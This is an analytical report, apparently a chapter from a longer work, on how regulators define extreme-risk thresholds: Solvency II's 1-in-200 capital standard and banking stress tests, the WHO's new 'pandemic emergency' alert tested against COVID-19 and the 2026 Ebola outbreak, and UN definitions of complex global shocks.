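The European Commission introduced a 99.5% confidence level as a working hypothesis in July 2005, which was close to existing practice. The European insurers' trade body CEA and the consulting firm Mercer Oliver Wyman (2005) compared solvency models and found them converging on a one-year confidence level, generally above 99.5%.

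The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report* (2007) equates the standard with a credit rating of about BBB, which means adequate but unremarkable financial strength. The Commission considered a stricter standard, closer to an A rating, but thought it would raise insurers' costs and make them less competitive abroad. It also considered a looser one, closer to BB, but thought it would protect policyholders less. A trial showed that the industry as a whole already had enough capital to meet the 99.5% standard, although some small insurers might have to raise more.

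So the 1-in-200 figure is a compromise between safety and cost, as any figure would be, rather than a scientific finding about where catastrophe begins.

The Commission said the standard could mean that one insurer would fail once in 200 years, or that one in every 200 insurers would fail each year. Neither reading shows whether insurers would fail separately or together. Among 1,000 insurers with exactly the required capital, an average of five would fail each year. That average could come from five unrelated failures every year, or from 199 years without failures followed by one in which all 1,000 failed. Policyholders could probably find new cover if five insurers failed, but no insurer would be left to sell it if all 1,000 did.

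In *What is a 1-in-200?* (2009), the insurance actuaries Heath, Campbell and colleagues made a similar objection to counting failed companies. They preferred to ask whether a particular company has a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year, given current conditions.

### Adding the risks together

Most insurers don't model everything at once. Under the standard formula they calculate a separate charge for each type of risk, such as market risk or life insurance risk, and then combine the charges. If Cᵢ is the charge for risk i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j, the combined charge is

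C = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ)

If two risks have capital charges of 100 and 60 and a correlation of 0.25, the combined charge is the square root of 100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60 = 16,600, or about 129. The insurer holds 129 instead of 160 because the two risks will probably not produce their worst losses in the same year. If the correlation were 0.75, it would need about 150.

The formula is exact when losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), but many insurance losses do not. *Difficult Risks and Capital Models* (Frankland, Eshun and colleagues, 2013) tested it on two uncorrelated risks that each needed £100 million of capital. The formula gave a total of about £141 million. Simulating the losses with a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards large values, gave £121 million. Both methods are common, and neither is obviously wrong.

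In that example, the formula was the more cautious method. The greater danger is that the correlations are wrong. Heath and colleagues pointed out that many links between risks appear only in an extreme event. A major earthquake could produce huge claims, bankrupt the reinsurers who were supposed to share them, and disrupt the markets where the insurer had invested.

### Other regulators' standards

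The Swiss Solvency Test requires an insurer to be able to cover its average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes over a year, rather than the loss at a single cut-off. International rules for banks use a 99.9% confidence level for credit risk. The European Commission noted that regulators usually justify this higher level on grounds of financial stability, since one bank's failure can bring down others.

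The table compares the capital each standard would require for the same risk. The second column assumes a normal distribution. The third assumes a much heavier tail, in which the chance of losing more than x is proportional to x⁻².

| Standard, over one year | Normal distribution | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II: 99.5% value at risk | 100 | 100 |
| Swiss Solvency Test: average of the worst 1% | 103 | 141 |
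| Bank credit risk: 99.9% value at risk | 120 | 224 |

The choice between the Swiss and EU standards hardly matters if losses follow a bell curve, but it matters a great deal for risks such as earthquakes and pandemics, where the worst events can be many times larger than the merely bad ones.

The newest of these standards is the first global capital standard for large insurance groups, which the IAIS, the international body of insurance supervisors, adopted in December 2024 (IAIS, 2024). Like the EU's, it aims at 99.5% value at risk over one year, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025). It covers groups that sell insurance in at least three jurisdictions, collect at least 10% of their premiums abroad and exceed a minimum size. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *IAIS approves new global standard for capital requirements* (2024) reported that there were 58 such groups and that American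 supervisors had promised to bring their own framework into line within two years.

### Losses beyond the cut-off

Value at risk is the loss that an insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. It doesn't measure how far the insurer's losses could exceed that amount. Two insurers can both have a value at risk of €100 million, even if one would lose €110 million in its worst years and the other €5 billion.

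An insurer could even have a huge risk and no capital requirement for it. A policy that pays out €1 billion with a probability of 0.4% a year costs nothing in 99.6% of years, so its value at risk at the 99.5% level is zero. The Swiss test, which averages the worst 1% of outcomes, would give €400 million, because the payout occurs in two-fifths of those outcomes.

Now suppose the insurer sells two such policies on unrelated events. The chance that at least one pays out is about 0.8%, and the value at risk rises from zero to €1 billion. If two companies with one policy each merged, the capital required for those policies would also rise from zero to €1 billion, which is perverse because the merger creates no new danger.

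The Commission knew about such weaknesses. It called the tail average an excellent measure in theory, but thought it would cost insurers more to use and would often be hard to calculate properly. It therefore chose value at risk, and let insurers with their own models use other measures that protect policyholders equally well. Its concern about the calculation was reasonable, because averaging the losses beyond the cut-off requires knowing what those losses would be, and insurers already have trouble estimating the cut-off itself.

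### Sixteen years of data

Heath and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a syndicate at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, had at best 16 years of usable data. The chance that any 16-year period includes a 1-in-200-year event is about 8%, so most syndicates were estimating a loss that did not appear in their records. Actuaries commonly fit a curve to 10 or 20 years of losses and extend it to estimate rarer ones. Adding older market disasters to the data can double or triple the estimates of extreme losses.

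Even long records leave the size of a 1-in-200-year loss uncertain. Frankland and colleagues reported that when actuaries fitted different curves to the same long history of UK share prices, one curve gave a 1-in-200-year fall of 75%, while under another even a 35% fall was rarer than 1 in 200 years. The EU's standard formula assumes a fall near the bottom of that range, 39% for shares listed in developed countries, before an adjustment for recent price movements.

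Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objected that even a complete 200-year record would be a poor guide. Two centuries earlier, Europe had just emerged from the Napoleonic Wars and there were no cars to insure. This is a good objection to treating 99.5% as a measurement, but a weaker one to having the rule, because an insurer with a rough estimate of a terrible year is still safer than one with none.

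Official estimates of extreme pandemic deaths can differ widely. The EU's standard formula for life insurance assumes that in a 1-in-200-year catastrophe, an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 insured people die within a year. In the UK register's pandemic scenario, up to 840,000 people die, or about 12.5 in every 1,000, and officials expect such a pandemic at least once a century. The UK scenario is about eight times as deadly as the insurers' event and at least twice as likely. Some of the gap is reasonable, since 840,000 is an upper limit and people with life insurance tend to be younger and healthier than average, but these differences seem unlikely to explain all of it.

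### Severe but plausible

A stress test avoids some of these problems because nobody has to say exactly how likely the scenario is. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, says a stress test is commonly described as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible" scenario. The committee did not define either word numerically. It warned that the statistics used to estimate the probability of a crisis tend to become unreliable during one, and told banks to give more weight to expert judgement.

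In 2018 the committee replaced these principles with more general ones meant to suit more banks and countries, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Updated Stress Testing Principles*.

The Bank of England applies the phrase "severe but plausible" to disruptions in service. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks and insurers must identify their important services, such as payments, and set the maximum tolerable disruption to each. By the end of March 2025, they had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They must assume that disruption will happen, so a bank can't dismiss a computer failure as too unlikely.

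The Bank accepts that a firm might miss its limits if power, transport or telecommunications failed. The nationwide power cut in the UK register could easily count as such a failure, so a bank may be able to treat it as beyond what its regulator expects it to withstand.

In the US, the Federal Reserve writes the scenario itself. Large banks must show that they could survive a "severely adverse" recession, which the Fed models on American recessions since the Second World War. In the scenario, unemployment normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach at least 10%. This approach makes "severe" much more precise and lets the Fed compare banks directly, but it also bases the test on one country's experience over about eighty years.

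### Starting from failure

In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a crisis and calculates how much it would lose. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes it has failed, for example by becoming insolvent or running out of cash, and works backwards to the events that could cause this.

The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank with large holdings of complex securities backed by loans. Its managers would first ask what could cause heavy losses on all these securities at once. They would then check whether the bank's protection against those losses would still work when nobody wanted to buy the securities and other firms were also in trouble. Before 2008, many banks had bought protection from specialist bond insurers. Those insurers weakened at the same time as the securities they had guaranteed, so the protection failed when the banks needed it.

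The great advantage of a reverse stress test over the usual kind is that managers cannot get a comfortable result by choosing a mild scenario, because the test assumes that the bank fails. But they can still dismiss every scenario that leads to failure as too far-fetched. The committee found that most senior managers saw little value in reverse tests before the crisis for that reason. A reverse test also does not determine how much capital a bank should hold, since a sufficiently bad event can ruin any bank.

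### What happened in 2008 and 2020

Both approaches did badly in 2008. The Basel Committee found that banks' "severe" scenarios had typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, which a bank could lose and still make a profit for the year. Risk managers who proposed harsher scenarios often had trouble persuading their boards, which considered extreme or unfamiliar ones implausible.

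Two large financial groups had published estimates of how much they could lose in a year far worse than 1 in 200. Frankland and colleagues compared these with what the groups lost in 2008:

| Group | Stated extreme loss | Stated frequency | Loss in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | $14.5–19.5 billion | 1 in 2,000 years | $99.3 billion |
| Fortis | €17.6 billion | 1 in 3,333 years | €28 billion |

If AIG's losses had followed a normal distribution, a loss of this size would be expected about once every 4 × 10⁶² years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. It is overwhelmingly more likely that the model was wrong than that AIG was unlucky. Both groups used the same kind of measure as Solvency II, which did not yet apply.

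Critics of these models argue that correlations rise in a crisis, and the Basel Committee explains how. Mortgage defaults made people doubt the value of mortgage-backed securities. Banks did not know which other banks owned the bad securities, so they stopped lending to each other and hoarded cash. Investors who could not sell their mortgage securities sold whatever else they could, so the prices of unrelated assets fell too. Data from calm years showed little of this link because it came from people's reactions to the crisis.

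In 2020 the results were better, but governments deserve much of the credit. In February the Fed had published a scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10%, and by April actual unemployment was almost 15%. Banks still withstood the downturn, helped by emergency payments to households and businesses, delayed loan repayments, and large purchases of bonds by the Fed. Nobody knows what the banks would have lost without that help, so the results don't show that the February scenario was severe enough.

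European insurers also escaped severe losses in 2020. Share prices fell by more than a third in about a month, close to the 39% fall assumed in the standard formula. COVID-19 killed roughly 80,000 people in the UK that year, or about 1.2 in every 1,000, while the formula assumes 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people. The death rate was lower among insured people, and markets soon recovered. Still, markets and mortality both moved towards their supposed 1-in-200 levels in the same year, although the formula sets the correlation between market risk and life insurance risk at just 0.25.

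Both crises also support the criticism that people judge plausibility by recent memory. In 2006 a nationwide fall in American house prices seemed far-fetched to many bankers, and in 2019 so did a government order to close most shops. The Basel Committee warned that memories of bad times fade during long periods of calm.

### Who should pay for the worst losses

Supervisors reply that capital is expensive. With the heavy tail in the earlier table, moving from a 99.5% to a 99.9% standard would more than double the capital an insurer had to hold. Insurers would pass on much of the cost, and some customers, such as families who could no longer afford flood insurance, would give up their cover and so get no benefit from the extra safety.

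Governments can also bear some losses more cheaply than companies. A state can spread the cost of a very rare disaster over decades of taxes, and a central bank can lend to sound firms that have run short of cash. The US terrorism insurance programme already divides losses between insurers and the government.

This is a good argument for limiting how much private capital insurers must hold, and it would be foolish to make every insurer prepare for a supereruption. But the argument is strongest when the government has agreed to the arrangement beforehand. The US government had no such agreement with AIG before 2008 and ended up committing about $182 billion to its rescue. Without an agreement, taxpayers may have to pay for extreme losses after shareholders have kept the profits from good years. A global catastrophe could also damage the government's own finances.

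Tighter rules can also make a crisis worse. If every insurer must restore its capital immediately after a crash, they may all sell shares at once and push prices down further. *How Not to Regulate Insurance Markets* criticizes Solvency II for using one-year falls in asset prices to set capital. A life insurer that will not pay most claims for thirty years can often wait for prices to recover. The EU partly accepted this concern. Its formula lowers the capital charge for shares after prices have fallen, and supervisors can give insurers more time to recover after an exceptional crash. That seems right, although it makes the standard most flexible in the extreme conditions it is meant to cover.

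### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The EU has revised Solvency II without changing the 99.5% standard. A directive of January 2025 began the changes, and the Commission published the detailed rules on 18 February 2026. The rules change the treatment of long-term shareholdings and securitised loans, and the margin that insurers add to their expected claims, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The law firm Ashurst says they also revise correlations in the market risk calculation. In July, the EU's insurance supervisor finished the remaining guidelines, including some on insurers that manage their cash badly (EIOPA, 2026). All the changes apply from 30 January 2027.

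The European Commission says one aim of its amending regulation is to direct more savings into productive investment. An insurer's required capital can therefore change even if its business and the official "1 in 200" confidence level do not.

In the scenario for the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 banks would together have lost more than $550 billion and stayed above their minimum capital. Banks had long complained that they could not see how the Fed calculated their losses, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite comments on its scenarios before each test. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal because he feared it would weaken the test. The banks' complaint is reasonable, but a bank that knows the models and scenario in advance can arrange its investments to do well on the test without becoming much safer.

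For 2026, the European Central Bank chose a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. It asked 110 banks to find events, such as a war or sanctions, that could reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Each bank had to look for its own weak points, which a common scenario might miss. This makes the results harder to compare. A three-point loss would also damage most banks but leave them well short of failure.

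The Bank of England has tried to include the reactions that earlier tests left out. In a system-wide exercise that ended in 2024, it asked some fifty banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock, then examined how those responses would affect everyone else. It began a second exercise in December 2025, on private equity and private credit, where firms invest in or lend to companies outside public markets. It plans to publish the final results in early 2027.

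## The "pandemic emergency" in the International Health Regulations

When a disease starts to cross borders, the director-general of the WHO, currently Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides how serious the outbreak is under the International Health Regulations. Until September 2025, he could declare only one kind of alert, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). He can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", which is a higher level of the same alert.

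### How the single alert worked

The WHO's member states created the category of "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC) in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers public health in other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. "Disease" includes any illness that could do significant harm, whatever its origin, so a radiation leak could qualify.

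A government that detects a worrying event must answer four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

The director-general then consults the government and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee, a group of experts whom the director-general chooses for that event. The government can object, but neither it nor the committee can veto the director-general's decision. In July 2022 the committee's members could not agree on whether mpox was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one anyway.

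After declaring a PHEIC, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers for fever. These expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

### Why one alert seemed too few

The WHO issued the same alert for polio in 2014, when the wild virus paralysed a few hundred people, and for COVID-19 in 2020, so a health minister could not tell from the alert which kind of emergency to expect.

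The all-or-nothing choice may also have delayed the declaration of a PHEIC for COVID-19. The Emergency Committee was split when it first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020. Several members thought it was too early for a PHEIC, partly because there was no milder option, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level. Tedros declared a PHEIC a week later, on 30 January.

Many governments did little in February. On 11 March, Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, and over the next two weeks much of the world shut its schools and borders. Critics concluded that the word "pandemic", which then had no legal meaning in the Regulations, had prompted more action than the formal emergency declaration. Their criticism is only partly fair, because pictures of overwhelmed Italian hospitals probably persuaded more ministers than either.

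The US government proposed a broad revision of the Regulations in January 2022, and other states added their own proposals, more than 300 in all. One proposal was an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, reports that member states rejected it. They added a level above the PHEIC instead of one below it, so a committee with the same doubts as in January 2020 would still have no milder option.

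### The argument over "pandemic" in 2009

Member states also had to agree on a definition of "pandemic", a term whose meaning had caused trouble during the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak. At the time, the WHO used a six-phase scale for influenza outbreaks. The top phase required sustained outbreaks in communities in at least two WHO regions, regardless of how ill people became.

Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, declared phase six on 11 June 2009 and described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase six, and they bought large stocks of vaccine that mostly went unused. Critics noticed that in May the WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". They suspected that officials had made it easier to declare a pandemic, perhaps to please drug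 companies.

The WHO replied that severity had never been part of the formal criteria. An independent review published in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but criticised the WHO for having no consistent way to measure severity.

Defining a pandemic by spread alone is practical because officials can track spread quickly, whereas early estimates of death rates are often badly wrong. The argument for also considering severity is that most people take "pandemic" to mean something terrible, but the 2009 H1N1 virus killed roughly as many people worldwide as an ordinary influenza season.

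### The 2024 definition

Under the amended Regulations, a pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Is a high risk of it enough? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A communicable disease is the cause | No | Very little |
| Wide geographical spread "to and within multiple States" | Yes | How many states, and how much spread in each |
| Health systems in those states cannot cope | Yes | Whether this must be true of all of them |
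| Substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade | Yes | How much is "substantial" |
| A need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving whole governments and societies | No | How much more than an ordinary PHEIC needs |

The first condition excludes radiation leaks and chemical accidents, however many countries they affect. They can still be PHEICs.

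The words "to and within" mean that the disease must spread inside multiple countries as well as reach them, or be at high risk of doing so. A few infected travellers in each of thirty countries would not be enough by themselves.

The definition accounts for severity through its tests for health systems and disruption. A virus that gave everyone a mild cold would probably fail both. Judged on its eventual effects, the 2009 influenza would probably have failed as well, because most hospitals coped. But in April 2009, early reports from Mexico suggested a much deadlier virus, and a director-general could reasonably have found a high risk of worse effects. The new definition resolves the old argument about what the word means, but the director-general still has to predict how severe a new disease will be with little evidence.

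The disruption test includes disruption to travel and trade, which governments often cause themselves by closing borders. If enough governments overreacted to a moderate outbreak, they would help to satisfy the test.

The phrase "or is at high risk of" matters most, because it lets the director-general act before hospitals fill up. The Regulations do not attach a percentage to "high", and they apply it separately to spread, health systems and disruption. These three outcomes are closely linked, since a disease that overwhelms hospitals in many countries will almost certainly disrupt their economies. If each had a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all three would therefore be much nearer 70% than the figure of about 34% that would apply if they were unrelated.

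There are no numbers anywhere in the definition, so a pandemic emergency needs no particular count of deaths, cases or countries.

### COVID-19 on 30 January 2020

On the day Tedros declared the PHEIC, the WHO had counted 7,818 confirmed cases of COVID-19 and 170 deaths. All the deaths and all but 82 of the cases were in China. The event easily met the test for a PHEIC because the virus was new, it had reached 18 other countries, and no country could track it alone.

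It would have been much harder to decide whether the outbreak met the higher test. The disease was obviously communicable and needed international action. Disruption had begun, because China had locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and airlines were cancelling flights. But most cases abroad were in travellers, with only a handful of local infections, and only Wuhan's hospitals were in serious trouble. A declaration would have had to rest on forecasts about spread and health systems. Tedros could have defended one because the WHO rated the global risk as "high" that day, but he could also have defended waiting.

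By 28 February, Italy, Iran and South Korea had large outbreaks, and the WHO had raised its global risk rating to "very high". Under the new definition, the WHO could clearly have given its strongest warning about two weeks before Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, and perhaps six weeks before.

The 2022 mpox outbreak reached more than 100 countries and spread within many of them, but it would not have qualified as a pandemic emergency because relatively few patients needed hospital care.

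### What a declaration changes

Some legal effects follow from any PHEIC. The WHO can more widely share information that governments gave it in confidence. It must assess which countries need vaccines, treatments and tests, and work to remove barriers to getting them. States must help each other and the WHO on request, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

Moving from a PHEIC to a pandemic emergency adds almost nothing to this list. The duties that the Regulations give the WHO and governments generally apply to any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". The recommendations are non-binding at both levels. A country may go further than the WHO advises, for example by refusing entry to travellers, but it must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons.

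For now, the higher "pandemic emergency" level is therefore mainly a stronger warning. It could still be useful, since ministers pay attention to warnings, but many supporters and opponents of the amendments seem to believe it does more than that.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would give the term more force. According to Burci, it copies the definition from the Regulations and relies on the director-general's decision instead of creating a separate process.

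The agreement includes a plan for sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that join would give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as they make them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

The director-general's choice of label would then affect who got vaccinated first. Countries without vaccine factories would have good reason to press for an early declaration, while some manufacturers and their host governments might prefer a late one.

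None of this is in force. Countries must first agree on the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex, which will set out how the sharing works. Negotiators began in July 2025 and agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Later that month, the assembly told them to submit the result to its 2027 annual meeting or to an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

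### Rejections and the sovereignty objection

The assembly adopted the amendments to the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September for most states that had not rejected them.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Burci counts seven that did so for procedural reasons. Canada and Germany, for example, said they could not complete domestic approval by the deadline, and they can withdraw their rejections once they complete it. An earlier amendment had cut the time for rejecting changes from 18 months to 10, and Burci doubts that this was wise. It looks like a mistake, since it led several states that supported the amendments to formally reject them.

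The rejections by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem political. The US rejection is the most striking, because an earlier US administration had started the revision. The United States gave no reasons in its formal note, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said publicly that the amendments were vague and threatened American sovereignty.

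*New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) calls the rejections misguided because the amendments give the WHO no power to enforce anything. The WHO stresses that it cannot order lockdowns, compulsory vaccination or border closures, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025).

This answers the legal objection. It is a stronger objection where a WHO declaration automatically triggers a government's own laws or contracts, as happened with the vaccine contracts in 2009. But the government wrote those laws and signed those contracts, and it can choose a different trigger without rejecting the amendments.

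Rejecting the amendments also achieves very little, because every pandemic emergency is a PHEIC. A state that keeps to the older Regulations would still receive the same non-binding advice about the outbreak. However, Burci expects some legal uncertainty if the director-general declares a pandemic emergency, a type of alert that eleven states have not accepted.

### Ebola in 2026

Tedros has not declared a pandemic emergency so far, but he had to consider one in May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda reported cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May he declared a PHEIC but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. He had consulted both governments but had not yet convened the Emergency Committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said no director-general had declared a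 PHEIC before convening the committee.

WHO's announcement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), goes through the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern one by one. It cites 80 suspected deaths in Congo and two confirmed cases in Kampala, both in people who had travelled from Congo. It gives no reasons for its decision on whether the outbreak was a pandemic emergency. The committee met two days later and agreed with both decisions.

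The outbreak then grew, and by 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). It is the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that in August Tedros again found that it was not a pandemic emergency, though according to WHO's summary the committee considered its growth and spread to be "of grave concern". In November he kept the PHEIC in place, and there is no sign that he has raised it to a pandemic emergency.

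The outbreak was probably not declared a pandemic emergency because of its limited geographic spread. Uganda had controlled its outbreak by August. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that by mid-November Kenya and Nigeria, which had also had cases, were waiting to complete the 42 days without a new case needed to declare their outbreaks over. Congo's health system was clearly struggling, since 452 of the 720 most recent deaths had happened outside treatment centres, but a pandemic emergency requires wide spread within several states, or a high risk of it.

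A disease can therefore kill about half the people it infects, and thousands of people in one country, without qualifying for the WHO's highest alert. The word "pandemic" makes sense here, but "highest" makes less sense because it suggests that everything below that level is less deadly.

The finding was also less obvious than it looks. In May the WHO rated the risk to the surrounding region as "high" (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and Congo has nine neighbours. A high risk to the region sounds close to a high risk of spread "to and within multiple States". The WHO may read "wide" as more than one region, or it may have expected neighbouring hospitals to cope, but it did not explain its reasoning in the announcement.

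### Whether the lower alert now counts for less

Some critics worry that a PHEIC will seem less urgent now that a higher alert exists. A donor who hears that an outbreak is "not a pandemic emergency" may decide to wait. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* already calls the PHEIC the WHO's second-highest alert, though the outlet had called it the highest in an earlier report on mpox.

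The change could also help, because a less alarming PHEIC is easier to declare early. During the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the same part of Congo, Tedros declared a PHEIC only after almost a year and more than 1,600 deaths. In 2026 he did so within days, with ten confirmed cases. The lack of a vaccine probably explains his speed better than the new system does, but there is little evidence yet that the higher level has made him reluctant to use the lower one.

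The definition is vague, but numerical thresholds would probably make it worse. In May 2026 laboratories had tested only 13 of the first samples from Congo, and eight were positive, while officials suspected 246 more cases. A threshold of 100 confirmed cases would have made the alert depend on how fast laboratories could work, delaying it in the places with the fewest laboratories.

A better remedy would be for the WHO to explain, whenever it declares a PHEIC, whether each condition for a pandemic emergency is met and why. It already publishes its reasons for declaring a PHEIC. After a few outbreaks, governments would have a much clearer idea of what "wide", "substantial" and "high risk" mean in practice.

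## Catastrophic and existential risk in United Nations texts

The WHO's director-general can declare an emergency only over a threat to public health. In September 2021 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of the UN. He proposed a way for the UN to respond to a worldwide crisis of any kind, and warned that some of the risks facing humanity are existential. Over the next three years diplomats negotiated a definition of "complex global shock", while the UN's disaster specialists worked separately on definitions of catastrophic and existential risk.

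### Our Common Agenda

Guterres presented extreme risks as the opposite of global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. He argued that if governments fail to provide these goods, the world gets public "bads" instead. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) quotes his statement that humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age. He thought new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals had since added to the danger.

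He used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining them, and called for an effort to "better define and identify" such risks. Nuclear war is an obvious candidate, but without an exact threshold it is hard to say which other dangers belong in the same group.

Guterres also proposed that the UN publish a Global Risk Report and set up an "Emergency Platform" to bring together governments, international lenders, companies and scientists in a worldwide crisis. The Platform would start "automatically in crises of sufficient scale and magnitude", but his report left the criteria to be decided later.

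### Complex global shocks

The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) describes a complex global shock as an event with "severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of the global population" and secondary effects across several sectors. This policy brief of 9 March 2023 is one of eleven that Guterres wrote for negotiations before the 2024 Summit of the Future, according to Kosolapova.

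This definition sets a much lower threshold than definitions of existential risk do. It requires no deaths or lasting damage, and Guterres gave two examples since 2000, COVID-19 and the rise in the cost of living in 2022. According to the UN, the 2022 crisis affected more than a billion people, or about an eighth of humanity, so that share is enough to be a "significant proportion", although the brief gives no minimum.

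It lists seven kinds of possible shock:

- large climatic or environmental events
- pandemics with wider effects
- deliberate or accidental events involving a biological agent
- disruptions to the flow of goods, people or money
- destructive activity in cyberspace, or a loss of digital connections
- a major event in outer space that disrupts vital systems on Earth
- unforeseen risks

Nuclear war is not on the list, though Guterres used it as his main example of an existential risk in 2021. It may be missing because the UN already has a Security Council to deal with wars. A nuclear war could still count through its effects on trade or the climate.

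Before deciding whether to convene the Platform, the secretary-general would weigh how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved, and whether existing bodies could handle it. He would also consult the president of the General Assembly, the governments and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. The word "automatically" is therefore misleading, since it seems to mean only that he would not need a new vote by member states each time.

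Once convened, the Platform would have had fairly modest powers. It would have been a set of procedures rather than a permanent body, with staff on loan from UN agencies and start-up costs met from existing budgets. Participants would have promised to contribute money, expertise or policy changes, and the UN would have tracked whether they did so. The Platform would have run for a fixed period, which the secretary-general could have extended for as long as necessary.

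### What governments objected to

According to Hoffman (2024), *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, most governments saw value in the idea, and those in western and northern Europe were its most vocal supporters. The strongest critics were China and members of the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, though none seems to have rejected it entirely.

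One complaint was that a crisis would qualify only if it hurt rich countries. Hoffman gives the example of debt crises, which do far more damage in poor countries than in the countries that lend to them. The complaint is weak against the definition itself, which is based on numbers of people rather than wealth. It is stronger against the four factors, because one measure of severity was the effect on global economic indicators. Low-income countries have several hundred million people but produce less than 1% of the world's output, so even if all their economies shrank badly, the global figures would barely change.

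Some governments also feared that the UN would use a declared shock to justify interfering in their internal affairs. The brief promised full respect for sovereignty and proposed no power for the UN to send anyone into a country uninvited. But a government could still come under pressure to accept help on terms it disliked.

Other critics thought the Platform was unnecessary. The best evidence for their view is that in April 2022, without any new authority, Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance and recruited six heads of state and government to promote its work. The General Assembly welcomed the group a month later. A standing procedure might have saved some weeks, but the secretary-general was able to act without one.

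Guterres also avoided fixed numerical thresholds because he thought such data could mislead, while some critics wanted them as an automatic trigger that would keep politics out of the decision. The critics have a point, since a secretary-general who depends on powerful governments may hesitate to declare a crisis that embarrasses one of them. But a count of people affected would be slow to produce and easy to dispute, and the governments with the most to hide would often supply it.

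A more basic problem was that the proposal came with no new funds. Hoffman reports that UN humanitarian appeals routinely fall more than a third short of their targets. Some G77 countries wanted whoever caused a shock to pay more of the cost. That would be fair in principle, but governments would probably spend the first months of a crisis arguing over who was to blame.

### From the brief to the Pact

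Member states negotiated the Platform as part of the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of the 2024 summit. By late August, the draft Pact had a longer definition than the brief:

| Part of the definition | Policy brief, March 2023 | Draft Pact, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Severely disruptive" | "Severely disruptive and adverse" |
| Reach | A significant proportion of the global population | A significant proportion of countries and of the global population |
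| Spread | Secondary impacts across several sectors | Impacts across several sectors |
| Response | Not part of the definition | Needs action by whole governments and societies |
| Armed conflict | Not mentioned | Not a complex global shock "by itself" |

Adding "countries" makes the test stricter. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so a disaster confined to those two would easily have met the brief's test. The same disaster might fail the Pact's test, because they are only two of the UN's 193 members. A crisis that struck every small island state and nobody else would fail on population, because those states make up about a fifth of the UN's members but have less than 1% of the world's people.

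The clause on responses is partly circular, because the label is meant to bring about a response by many governments and sectors, and an event now qualifies for the label by needing such a response.

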